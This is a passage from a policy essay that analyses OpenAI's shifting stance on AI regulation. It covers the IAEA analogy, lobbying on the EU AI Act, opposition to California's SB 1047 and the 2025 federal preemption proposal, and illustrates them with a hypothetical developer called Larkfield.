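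Between the essay and this submission, Altman proposed another test, based on company size. Reuters' *OpenAI against regulation of smaller AI startups* (2023) quotes him at a conference in New Delhi saying that OpenAI wanted no regulation of smaller companies, only "on ourselves and people bigger". At the same event, according to Business Standard, he still called for audits, licenses and safety tests before deployment. But a company's size is a poor guide to what its models can do. If Larkfield has forty employees and its model Heron can shut down a hospital network, a size threshold exempts Larkfield even though a capability threshold would cover it. Altman had recognized this problem in May, when he told the Senate that smaller models could still do great harm.

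The essay also doesn't say who should set the threshold. Developers would be deciding when their own obligations begin, while governments would need evidence about capabilities that is mostly held by developers. Belfield notes that governments have mostly used computing power as a substitute for capabilities, usually with the same threshold of 10^26 operations that Anderljung and colleagues suggested. This lets a regulator determine whether a developer needs a license before anyone knows how dangerous the new model is, which is convenient but will sometimes cover a harmless model or miss a harmful one.

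Larkfield might also bring Heron close to the threshold gradually, through monthly updates that each make it slightly better at finding security holes, so that no single update looks like a new kind of model. The essay has no rule for whether Larkfield must warn the agency when Heron comes near the threshold, or stop updating it until inspectors arrive. It also has no rule for whether Larkfield must withdraw Heron if it crosses the threshold with a million people already using it. Gradual release makes these situations more likely.

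### How far the IAEA comparison holds

OpenAI's proposed agency would have been stronger than the IAEA. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing dual-use technologies* that IAEA inspectors report to a board of 35 countries, which can refer a violation to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions or resort to military action, but the IAEA has no authority to act directly. In 2002, an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear program, and IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had broken its treaty obligations. Sanctions and negotiations led to an agreement in 2015, which the United States left in 2018. An AI agency that could restrict deployment on its own authority would need powers that governments have not given the IAEA.

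Critics more often object that inspectors would have too little to measure in AI systems. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, point out that routine inspections can detect tiny traces of the special materials a nuclear weapon requires, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, while software leaves no such traces. They prefer a model closer to the Food and Drug Administration's, with staged launches, audits and risk assessments.

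Belfield answers that training a frontier model depends heavily on physical resources. If past trends continue, a training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants supply. The equipment also comes from fewer companies than nuclear equipment does. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while each of the nuclear-related goods that exporting countries jointly control has 6 to 59. This supports OpenAI's suggestion of tracking computing power and energy.

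Still, counting chips does not show what the finished model can do, and Belfield accepts that the model itself may be intangible. If thieves copy Heron's weights, they can take them to another country without moving the machines that trained the model. Control over the chips is also imperfect. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China and notes that better algorithms can reduce the need for chips. The comparison therefore holds reasonably well for large training runs but much less well for what happens to a model afterwards.

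Miles Brundage, who is thanked in the OpenAI essay's acknowledgments, reconsidered the idea in June 2025, during the bombing of Iran. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, he favors such an agency and thinks computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones. But he expects inspectors to have trouble keeping track of the hundredth-largest data center, or noticing that a company has switched off a safety feature because it was slowing down automated AI research.

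Brundage also borrows the idea of "breakout time", the interval between a country's decision to build a nuclear weapon and the moment it has one. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a weapon, which left time to negotiate. He thinks a dangerous change in AI might take months, hours or even seconds. If breakout time is very short, a developer could be exempt from inspection one day and past the danger threshold the next. An agency would have to start inspecting well below that threshold, which would mean auditing some of the models OpenAI wanted to exempt.

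Countries would also have to agree on what they were trying to prevent. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) replied to OpenAI that states act together only once they agree on the threat, and that nobody had yet shown a credible way AI could destroy the world. Belfield hopes that government testing of new models will supply the evidence. Even then, rivals may distrust the arrangement. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, several of which discuss the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of atomic energy. One concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China could easily suspect the same of a threshold proposed by an American company and enforced by Washington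 through its hold on the chip supply.

The least coercive parts of the IAEA's work are the easiest to copy. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assessed 24 of the agency's tools. Independent researchers could build a database of public information about AI projects without anyone's permission, and companies could voluntarily report more than they do now. Krawec found a compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data center much less feasible, because it would require a central authority that does not exist.

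## Two binding bills: the EU AI Act and California's SB 1047

The European Union had already drafted a binding AI law when Altman proposed a licensing agency to the Senate. The AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and university admissions. Developers of high-risk systems have to manage the risks, test for bias and document the system in detail before selling it, as OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024) explains. Most other systems face little more than a duty to tell people they are dealing with AI.

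Language models fit badly into this scheme because they have no single use. A model that summarizes novels for one customer can rank job applicants for another. In 2022 European legislators were deciding whether to treat such general-purpose systems as high-risk. Doing so would have imposed the heavy duties on OpenAI as well as its customers.

### What OpenAI asked European officials to change

For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, a TIME investigation, Perrigo (2023) obtained the European Commission's records of its dealings with OpenAI. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022 and expressed concern that the law would make general-purpose systems high-risk by default. An official with knowledge of the meeting told Perrigo that the employees never explained what good regulation should look like. That September, OpenAI sent a seven-page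 white paper to the Commission and the Council, which represents the member governments. TIME published the paper in full.

In the white paper, OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system "by itself", although customers could put it to high-risk uses. A draft from the French government, which had been chairing the Council, would have exempted the developer of a general-purpose system if the system's instructions ruled out all high-risk uses. But the developer would lose the exemption if it had "sufficient reasons" to think people might misuse the system anyway.

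OpenAI objected that this would reward ignorance. If Larkfield forbade its customers to screen job applicants with Heron, then investigated and found that some of them did, it would lose its exemption, while a competitor that never investigated would keep its own. OpenAI proposed that a developer should stay exempt if it ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed how people might misuse the system, and took reasonable steps against the risks it found. The objection was a good one, but the remedy was also very convenient for OpenAI, which said it already did all of this.

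The company had three further requests:

- A committee report in the European Parliament would have made a system high-risk if it wrote text that a reader could mistake for a person's. OpenAI feared that this covered everything GPT-3 produced, and wanted legislators to rely on the Act's separate duty to disclose AI-generated content.
- A developer had to repeat the official check on a high-risk system, called a conformity assessment, after any substantial modification. OpenAI wanted to exempt changes made for safety, so that it could quickly update a filter for hate speech, for example. If such a change later turned out to be harmful, the developer would have to reverse it and go through the assessment.
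- The lists of high-risk uses in education and employment were broad enough to include drafting exam questions and job advertisements. OpenAI suggested narrower wording that would cover AI systems making decisions about people.

OpenAI's request about safety changes follows from iterative deployment, which depends on changing a product already on sale. OpenAI agreed that systems making hiring decisions belonged in the high-risk category, and it supported a faster procedure for adding new uses. But it did not propose duties based on a model's capabilities, which were the basis of Altman's plan eight months later.

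### How far the lobbying worked

Parliament approved its version of the Act on June 14, 2023. Perrigo found that it no longer contained the clause on human-seeming text or the earlier wording that suggested general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. Parliament had also added an exemption for systems that merely assist a human decision. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, thought the new exemption closely matched what OpenAI wanted. He summarized the white paper as a plea to let the company regulate itself.

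The match between OpenAI's requests and the text does not prove that OpenAI caused the changes. Microsoft and Google, which had far larger lobbying operations, had been making the same case about general-purpose systems. TIME's documents show that OpenAI wrote to the Commission and the Council, but it was Parliament that introduced and then dropped the clause on human-seeming text. OpenAI may have reached members of Parliament another way, but the documents do not show this. According to The Decoder (2023), Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member, said in May 2023 that Altman might secure individual changes but would not alter the law's general direction, though as a legislator Lagodinsky had an obvious reason to say so.

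Parliament's text also replaced the high-risk label with a category of "foundation models", whose developers had to assess risks, prevent illegal output and disclose their use of copyrighted training material. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company supported this category. The final law of 2024 went further for the strongest models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risks" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must notify the Commission, evaluate the models and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. By Belfield's estimate, GPT-4 took twice that much computing, so the law attached these duties to a model OpenAI was already selling.

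TIME contrasted the lobbying with Altman's public calls for regulation, but the white paper predates ChatGPT, and Altman did not testify until the following May. This timing makes the lobbying look less hypocritical than TIME's contrast suggests. Altman's comments about the Act a week after he testified are stronger evidence of a double standard.

### The threat to leave and the code of practice

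On May 24, 2023, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the Act, but said it would try to comply first. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) lists the possible high-risk label among his concerns. DW reported that he called the draft "overregulating" but had heard that legislators were going to pull it back. The next day Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, accused him of attempting "blackmail" (Malay Mail, 2023). On May 26, Altman announced that OpenAI had no plans to leave. *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI says has no plans to leave Europe* (Reuters, 2023) described this as reversing a threat.

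The threat was conditional and lasted two days. But Altman had just told Congress that the pressure of regulation should fall on companies like his, and a legislature was now preparing to apply that pressure.

Once the Act was law, OpenAI cooperated with it, announcing in July 2025 that it would sign the code of practice for general-purpose models, which it had helped to draft. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) describes the code as a voluntary tool with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, which involves less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than other methods. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories also expected less scrutiny and smaller fines.

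Signing was in OpenAI's interest because the Act's duties applied whether it signed or not. Still, Meta refused, Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, and the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. OpenAI later described itself as the first US company to sign. In its announcement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, it promoted its plans for European data centers and complained that regulation had too often taken the limelight in Europe. OpenAI (2026) cited its signature and called for "regulatory simplification" in the same passage of its January 2026 economic blueprint for Europe.

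### What SB 1047 required

The California bill was much closer than the AI Act to the subject of Altman's testimony, because it dealt with catastrophic risks from frontier models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it, and both houses passed it in the last days of August 2024.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, as well as some expensive modified versions of those models. It sought to prevent mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage; equally severe crimes committed by an AI acting with little supervision; and comparable disasters. It excluded harms caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably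 find elsewhere.

Suppose Larkfield plans a successor to Heron that will cost $150 million in computing power. Before training starts, Larkfield must secure the model against theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol that sets out how it will test the model and when it would shut the model down. It must follow the protocol and publish a version with trade secrets and dangerous details removed. Before release, it must assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. If an unreasonable risk remains, it may not release the model.

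An outside auditor checks Larkfield's compliance every year from 2026. Larkfield must report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and may not punish employees who warn officials about the model. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a violation causes injury or property damage, or creates an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty can reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power for a first violation, which is $15 million for Larkfield, and 30 percent for later violations. The attorney general can also sue for damages and ask a court to order Larkfield to stop.

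Late amendments removed a proposed state regulator, according to Fortune (2024). The version that passed included a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The state would need the board's approval to update the computing thresholds, but the board could not license developers or approve models.

| | Altman's spoken proposal, May 2023 | SB 1047, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | License from a new agency, which can revoke it | None needed |
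| Models covered | Above a capability threshold, or a computing threshold as the easier option | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million |
| Tests | Specific tests that a model must pass before release | Tests that the developer designs; no release if an unreasonable risk remains |
| Audits | Independent experts check the model against the standards | Outside auditors check the developer's compliance every year |
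| Shutdown | Not among the reforms he listed | Developer must be able to shut the model down |
| Enforcement | Agency withdraws the license | Attorney general sues for penalties, damages or a court order |
| Level of government | Federal, with global coordination | State, giving way to any federal law that preempts it |

SB 1047 was weaker than Altman's plan on the most important point. His plan would have required Larkfield to satisfy the agency before the release, but the bill let it send the attorney general its signed statement of compliance up to 30 days afterward. A court could stop a dangerous release, but only after the state had found out about the danger and proved it. The main addition was the shutdown requirement, which covered only copies that the developer still controlled. The computing threshold, which left out GPT-4, was the one that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested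 the year before.

### Kwon's letter

On August 21, 2024, OpenAI sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill, signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon (OpenAI, 2024). Kwon wrote that the company supported the intent behind some of the bill's provisions, especially its focus on developing and deploying frontier systems safely, but he objected to California doing the regulating.

Kwon's main argument concerned national security. Protecting the country from biological or nuclear weapons is a federal job, and he thought that federal bodies such as the Commerce Department, the National Security Council and the intelligence agencies had expertise for it that a state board and a state attorney general lacked. He argued that if states competed with the federal government for the few people who understand these risks, each government would end up with too few. He added that rules for frontier models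 affect areas that states do not handle, such as export controls and the sharing of technology with allies. He also said that a clear federal framework would help the United States stay ahead of China.

This argument has some merit. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon may require classified knowledge, which a state attorney general's office is unlikely to have. But SB 1047 left the testing to developers and required them to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, so California would not have needed to run the tests itself. It would still have needed enough expertise to judge whether a company had been careless, which is a lot to expect of a state.

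Kwon also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, but he did not estimate how many might leave. He quoted Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, on the risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in the state.

As evidence that Washington was acting, Kwon cited the companies' voluntary commitments, President Biden's executive order on AI and three bills that OpenAI had endorsed. The Future of AI Innovation Act would give the new AI Safety Institute congressional backing, the CREATE AI Act would widen access to computing power and other research resources, and the National Science Foundation AI Education Act would train more people in AI. Kwon suggested that states work on subjects such as hiring bias, deepfakes and data center construction, but he did not endorse any state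 bill. He complained about a "patchwork of state laws" while Biden was still president, so OpenAI already preferred federal rules to state ones before Trump returned to office.

### The replies from Wiener and former employees

Wiener replied the same day in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), saying that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". This was slightly unfair, because Kwon had objected to giving enforcement to the attorney general and the new board. But Kwon had not objected to any of the bill's requirements for developers, and Wiener pointed out that OpenAI had already promised to perform the required safety evaluations.

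Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter, but doubted that it would. He recalled that California had passed a data privacy law while Congress did nothing, and that the companies that had threatened to leave over it had stayed. Moving out of the state would not exempt a company from SB 1047, which applied to any company doing business there. On national security, he cited endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defense.

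Two days later, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), who had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and legislative leaders. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, they called the federal bills "woefully inadequate" because the bills neither protected whistleblowers nor stopped a company from releasing a model that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They thought the fear of an exodus was contrived, and noted that OpenAI had made a similar threat over the EU's AI Act and then stayed.

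Saunders and Kokotajlo also alleged that OpenAI deployed GPT-4 in India in violation of its internal safety procedures. SB 1047 would not have applied to GPT-4, but it would have made that kind of lapse illegal for a larger model, which was the bill's main advantage over a voluntary commitment. Saunders and Kokotajlo were hardly neutral, since they accused OpenAI of threatening departing staff with the loss of millions of dollars in equity if they criticized the company. But most of their points about the bill can be checked against its text, and they hold up.

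They contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, a competitor that the bill would also have regulated. Anthropic had asked for specific changes, got some of them, and told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it still worried about overly broad enforcement. A frontier developer could evidently accept SB 1047 and negotiate over the parts it disliked.

### Whether OpenAI contradicted its 2023 proposal

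OpenAI could oppose SB 1047 without abandoning what Altman had told the Senate. He had proposed licensing by a federal agency, which would let a developer such as Larkfield know before a release that it had met the standard. Under SB 1047, Larkfield would have to decide for itself what "reasonable care" meant, and might learn from a court after a disaster that it had been wrong. A company could sincerely prefer licensing, though it is stricter, because it is more predictable. Altman had already warned senators against overly strict liability.

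Kwon made only the argument about federal authority. He did not write that liability was too uncertain, or mention licenses or tests that a model must pass. A letter explaining why Washington should regulate frontier models was the natural place to ask for the agency Altman had described fifteen months earlier, if OpenAI still wanted it.

The federal action Kwon appealed to was not under way, at least not in a form that would replace SB 1047. The three bills, as he described them, would support a testing institute, researchers and students. None would require OpenAI to do anything before releasing a model. SB 1047 would have yielded to a federal law that preempted it, so it did not prevent Congress from passing one. Kwon's letter did not name another state with a similar law, though he could have raised the fair worry that other states would copy California, each with changes, and that Congress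 would find fifty sets of rules harder to override than none.

The two positions do not contradict each other, but their practical effects differ greatly. In 2023 OpenAI endorsed strong regulatory powers that had only been suggested to Congress. In 2024 it opposed weaker duties that California's legislature was about to make binding, though it had already accepted most of them voluntarily. A company that saw a near-term need for outside control of frontier models might have accepted SB 1047 as a stopgap, as Anthropic more or less did.

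### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, mostly for reasons other than Kwon's. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, so a large system would face strict standards even for basic tasks.

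His first objection has some merit. The state could have lowered the computing threshold starting in 2027, but the $100 million minimum would have changed only with inflation, so a dangerous model that cost less would have stayed exempt. The second objection resembles OpenAI's argument in Brussels that risk depends on how people use a general-purpose model. It is less convincing for the harms SB 1047 covered, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even if most customers use it to write emails.

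Newsom disagreed with OpenAI on Kwon's central point. He rejected the view that California had no role in regulating potential threats to national security, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had not raised these criticisms while there was still time to amend it. Wiener wrote that the veto left the developers of extremely powerful AI with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". California passed its first frontier safety law, the narrower SB 53, in 2025.

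## The March 2025 submission: preemption in return for voluntary testing

In August 2024 Kwon had argued that the federal government, rather than California, should deal with frontier models. In January 2025 President Trump, who had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, ordered an AI Action Plan to sustain American dominance in the technology. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited suggestions, and on March 13 OpenAI (2025) sent it a 15-page submission signed by Chris Lehane, the company's vice president of global affairs. Most of it concerns export controls, copyright, infrastructure and the government's own use of AI. The opening chapter, on preemption, explains in less than two pages how OpenAI wanted the federal government to deal with frontier models.

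### The January blueprint

OpenAI had published the core of the idea in an economic blueprint on January 13, a week before Trump's inauguration. Axios' *OpenAI's new "blueprint"* (2025) reported that it called for nationwide "rules of the road" that would override differing state rules. The February edition, OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025), compares AI with the car. Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of every car with a flag. Lehane argued that this stunted the British car industry while American officials cleared the way for theirs, and he wanted the federal government to do the same for frontier models. The analogy omits that the federal government later set binding national standards for cars, such as emissions limits.

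Under the blueprint, a large language model developer could volunteer to help the government define evaluations, let it test models and exchange information with it. In return, the company would be exempt from state rules on the "types of risks that the same national security agencies would handle". A state presumably could not regulate a participant's precautions against biological weapons, but it could still regulate AI in hiring. OpenAI also called the states "laboratories for democracy", by which it meant places to try out AI in education and healthcare rather than rules for AI.

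OpenAI (2025) lists only workforce proposals as new in the February edition, so the exchange almost certainly dates from January. OpenAI therefore proposed it before the White House asked for suggestions, and a week before the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the model that Lehane cited in March as evidence of a shrinking American lead. The election had already taken place, though, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, linked the blueprint to the change of power and called it a pivot that rejected the need for government oversight. That goes a little too far, because OpenAI still expected developers to follow "clear, common-sense standards" and to be "held accountable when they don't", and it repeated this almost word for word in March. But OpenAI did not explain in either document who would hold developers to account, or how.

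### What a company would give and receive

In the March version, the Commerce Department would run the program, perhaps through a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute, and would give companies a single "front door" to the federal government. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, brings in its model Heron. Federal agencies would offer a secure site for testing it, and officials would learn what Heron can do. The department would also coordinate technical standards for evaluating frontier models and check foreign models for back doors. Larkfield could expect several things in return:

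- classified intelligence about threats, and tools for reducing the national security risks that frontier models make worse;
- an easier path to government contracts, including national security work;
- strong protection for any information it shares;
- fewer barriers to its own work in fields related to national security;
- "liability protections", including preemption of certain state rules.

Lehane was much vaguer about what the government would get in return, writing that it would receive "learnings and access, where appropriate". He did not specify which models Larkfield would have to submit for testing, whether it would have to do so before release, or whether officials could examine the weights. He set no passing mark and no duty to act on the results.

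If the testers found that Heron could shut down a hospital network, a state law like SB 1047 might forbid Larkfield to release the model until it had dealt with the danger. Under OpenAI's proposal, Larkfield could read the testers' report, release Heron anyway and, as far as the chapter specifies, keep its protection from the state law. Legal safe harbors normally protect companies for meeting a standard, but this one would have protected them for taking part in testing. Congress could have limited the protection to companies that fixed the problems testers found, but OpenAI did not ask for that condition.

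The incentive also depended on the states, because preemption helps Larkfield only if a state regulates frontier models. In March 2025 no state had a law like SB 1047 in force, so OpenAI was mostly asking for protection from future laws. If states passed such laws, companies outside the program would apparently have to obey them, which would be a good reason to join. Lehane made this less clear by also asking the government to guarantee that state legislation "does not undermine America's innovation lead", which sounds like relief for all companies, including those that stayed out.

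The White House could not grant preemption, the most valuable part of the bargain, on its own. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that preemption "will require an act of Congress". The executive branch could offer testing, intelligence and contracts without legislation, but Larkfield would still have to comply with California law. If Congress did act, the voluntary design might help the preemption law survive in court, because protecting companies that joined a federal program looks more like the federal right that saved the airline law than like a bare order to state legislatures.

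The footnote attracted attention in December 2025, when Trump was about to sign an order against state AI laws. National Law Review's *OpenAI's Footnote Problem* (2025) predicted that states would quote it in court as an admission by the order's main beneficiary. Quoting it would not help them much, because OpenAI was restating ordinary constitutional law and its opinion does not bind judges or the government.

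### Which state laws OpenAI wanted to displace

Lehane justified the proposal by arguing that companies needed relief from the "781 and counting proposed AI-related bills" that state legislators had introduced that year. Days later, in The Verge article *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?*, Nguyen (2025) reported 893 bills in 48 states, compared with 734 in all of 2024.

Those bills had little in common. According to Nguyen, some dealt with political deception or fake intimate images, and others with AI tools for running utilities during natural disasters. One encouraged using AI to search school libraries for objectionable content, which would create customers for AI companies. None of these would change how OpenAI tests a frontier model. Legislators also introduce far more bills than they pass.

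The sentence that describes the actual relief is much narrower. Participating companies would receive preemption from "state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security (e.g., CA SB 1047)". Read literally, this would displace a revived SB 1047 but not a ban on fake intimate images or Colorado's 2024 law on "high-risk" AI, which regulates systems according to their use. Yet in his introduction, Lehane complains about state laws modeled on the EU's, which describes Colorado's law far better than SB 1047.

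Readers disagreed about which state laws the request covered. Oliver Roberts, a law professor who supports preemption, took it to cover all 781 bills, writing in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) that preemption could eliminate them "instantly". Nguyen thought OpenAI's real target was SB 1047. Axios' interview with Lehane, *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era*, did not settle the matter, since it describes protection from "dozens" of state laws.

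The narrow reading is probably right, because OpenAI called its framework "tightly-scoped" and the January blueprint had a similar limit. But the figure of 781 made the problem look urgent, and solving the problem as Lehane described it would have required a much broader law than the one he requested. Two months later, Congress took up a moratorium that was similarly broad.

Even the narrow version would be hard to draft. Roberts suggested that Congress might displace only state rules on training, testing and deploying frontier models, and let states regulate particular uses, such as AI in job interviews. He admitted that the categories might be difficult to separate. Suppose a state requires Larkfield to test whether Heron encourages self-harm before teenagers can use it as a chatbot. That rule covers a particular use, but it also covers testing and deploying a frontier model, so Larkfield's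 lawyers would argue that federal law displaces it.

Just Security compared the submissions and found that Google and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, also supported preemption. Google's wording was broader than OpenAI's in one respect, because it covered state laws that "affect" frontier models, which could include rules about hiring software that uses those models. But Google wanted a "unified national framework" for frontier models, and the Business Roundtable wanted federal legislation that would both protect consumers and preempt state law. Anthropic and others asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and give it statutory authority to test models for national security risks.

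### The submission beside the 2023 testimony

Altman made his strongest proposal to Congress orally, in answer to Senator Kennedy. The table compares that proposal with what OpenAI asked of the White House 22 months later.

| | Altman's spoken proposal, May 2023 | OpenAI's submission, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Every developer above a capability threshold | Nobody; companies of any size may join |
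| What triggers a duty | Building or releasing a model above the threshold | Nothing; a company decides to take part |
| Who can stop a release | A licensing agency, if the model fails its tests or the developer loses its license | Only the developer |
| What happens to a company that stays out | It may not build or release models above the threshold | It forgoes the benefits and apparently remains subject to state law |
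| Harms named | Self-copying models, biological agents, manipulation, disinformation, lost jobs and others | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; espionage; foreign manipulation of models |

The gap remains wide even when compared with Altman's milder written testimony, in which he wanted licensing or registration "alongside incentives for full compliance". By 2025 OpenAI had dropped the requirements and kept only the incentives, so Larkfield would not even have had to register Heron.

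OpenAI's position on liability had also changed. In 2023 Senator Graham asked Altman about Section 230, the law that shields internet companies from most lawsuits over what their users post. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Altman called for "clear responsibility by the companies" and agreed that OpenAI was not claiming that kind of legal protection. In 2025 OpenAI asked for liability protections "including" preemption, which implies that it wanted others as well. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI wanted protection only from state rules on frontier model security, because a user injured by bad medical advice could still sue. Lehane did not state that limit.

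The submission lists a few serious harms. Lehane wrote of "national security risks that are exacerbated by frontier models", such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, which overlap with the harms in SB 1047. He also warned about China stealing American technology and manipulating Chinese models that other countries use. In nearly all of these cases, the danger comes from a hostile person or government with access to AI.

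The 15-page submission does not mention misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend), the loss of human control over AI, or existential risk. Altman had barely raised these dangers with the Senate either, though he had given Kennedy the example of the self-copying model, and the submission has no equivalent. The administration wanted to hear about American dominance, so OpenAI had little reason to dwell on such dangers in its comment, and their absence is weak evidence about what its staff believed.

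The contrast with 2023 is harder to explain where the submission discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI). Altman had told Senator Hirono that licensing was for the approach to AGI, which might take a long time. In March 2025, OpenAI wrote that the American AI industry "approaches artificial general intelligence", and it expected AGI to produce more freedom, productivity and prosperity. By Altman's own test, the case for a license should have grown stronger. The submission did not mention the 2023 proposal. Nor did it argue, as it might have, that "approaching" could still mean years away, or that experience had shown gradual release to be safer than OpenAI once feared.

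### Lehane's defense and the criticism

In an interview published by Insurance Journal (2025), Lehane said companies should have an incentive to work with the AI Safety Institute, and that part of that incentive should be avoiding "the state stuff". He said the state approach would not be "anywhere near as good as what the federal level would be".

This is convincing as a claim about testing, for the reasons Kwon had given in his letter on SB 1047. But Lehane was comparing a federal test with a state law, which do different things. Officials could learn from an excellent test that Heron is dangerous without gaining any power to act, whereas even a clumsy state law might require Larkfield to take reasonable care. States could also have relied on federal test results while keeping their own penalties.

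Fortune (2025) pointed out that the Trump administration had gutted the AI Safety Institute through mass firings, so OpenAI was offering to send its models to an office that was losing the people who would examine them. A company that expected thorough testing should have worried about this, but for the institute itself, OpenAI asked only that it be "reimagined". OpenAI also asked the government to coordinate expertise from across the national security agencies, which might have made up for some of the loss.

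Lehane's interview with Axios suggests why he thought a voluntary program was enough. He described a "vibe shift" in how people saw AI, and said that "maybe the biggest risk here is actually missing out on the opportunity". He added that companies like OpenAI had become "pretty comfortable" with how they were deploying AI. One would expect such confidence after two years of iterative deployment without a catastrophe. Those years are decent evidence about the risks of the models OpenAI had released, but much weaker evidence about the more capable successors for which Altman had wanted licenses.

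Nguyen criticized OpenAI's proposal for lacking a national framework to replace state rules. In the same article, Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, a libertarian research institute, said that the preemption proposal "confuses me a little bit, as someone who's thought about this issue a lot". His confusion is more telling than an opponent's would have been, because he wanted federal preemption to succeed. He had long warned that states would overregulate AI, and he later published his own proposal for federal preemption in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*.

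OpenAI used the word "framework" and wanted the Commerce Department to coordinate technical standards. Fortune described the framework most accurately when it said it "would not set rules". Developers could ignore the standards without penalty, and those that participated would be exempt from state rules that might otherwise have made up for the lack of federal ones. OpenAI did not respond to Nguyen's request for comment. In June 2026, it published a blueprint for a federal framework, which researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology describe as building on state laws, including California's SB 53.

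### What the Action Plan adopted

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) in July, shortly after the Senate rejected the moratorium. The plan did not preempt state law or offer liability protection to companies that submitted to testing. Instead, the administration planned to put financial pressure on the states. Agencies that fund AI projects would work with the Office of Management and Budget to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make the money less effective, MeriTalk reported. The Federal Communications Commission would also examine whether state AI rules interfered with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934.

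The administration softened this by accepting in the plan that states had the right to pass "prudent laws" that did not restrict AI too much, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. But TechTarget reported complaints that the plan did not define which laws were too restrictive. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports said that states could not tell which federal funds they might lose. A governor deciding whether to sign a frontier safety bill would have to guess whether the bill would count as too restrictive and how much federal money the state might lose.

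Opponents described the funding condition as the moratorium under a different name, according to Route Fifty's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets states with 'burdensome' regulations* (2025). The condition had a similar aim but much less force, because a state that did not need the money, or did not believe it would be withheld, could still pass whatever laws it liked, and companies would have to obey them. The plan changed nothing directly for Larkfield. If California enacted a new version of SB 1047, Larkfield would have to comply whether or not it had let federal officials test Heron.

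The policy was broader than OpenAI's request in another way, since it could be used against a state's rules on hiring or deepfakes as well as its rules on frontier models. That scope was closer to Lehane's complaint about 781 bills than to his proposed remedy. The resemblance does not show that OpenAI shaped the policy, because Google and the Business Roundtable had also complained about fragmented state rules, and Republicans in Congress had just tried to stop states from enforcing them.

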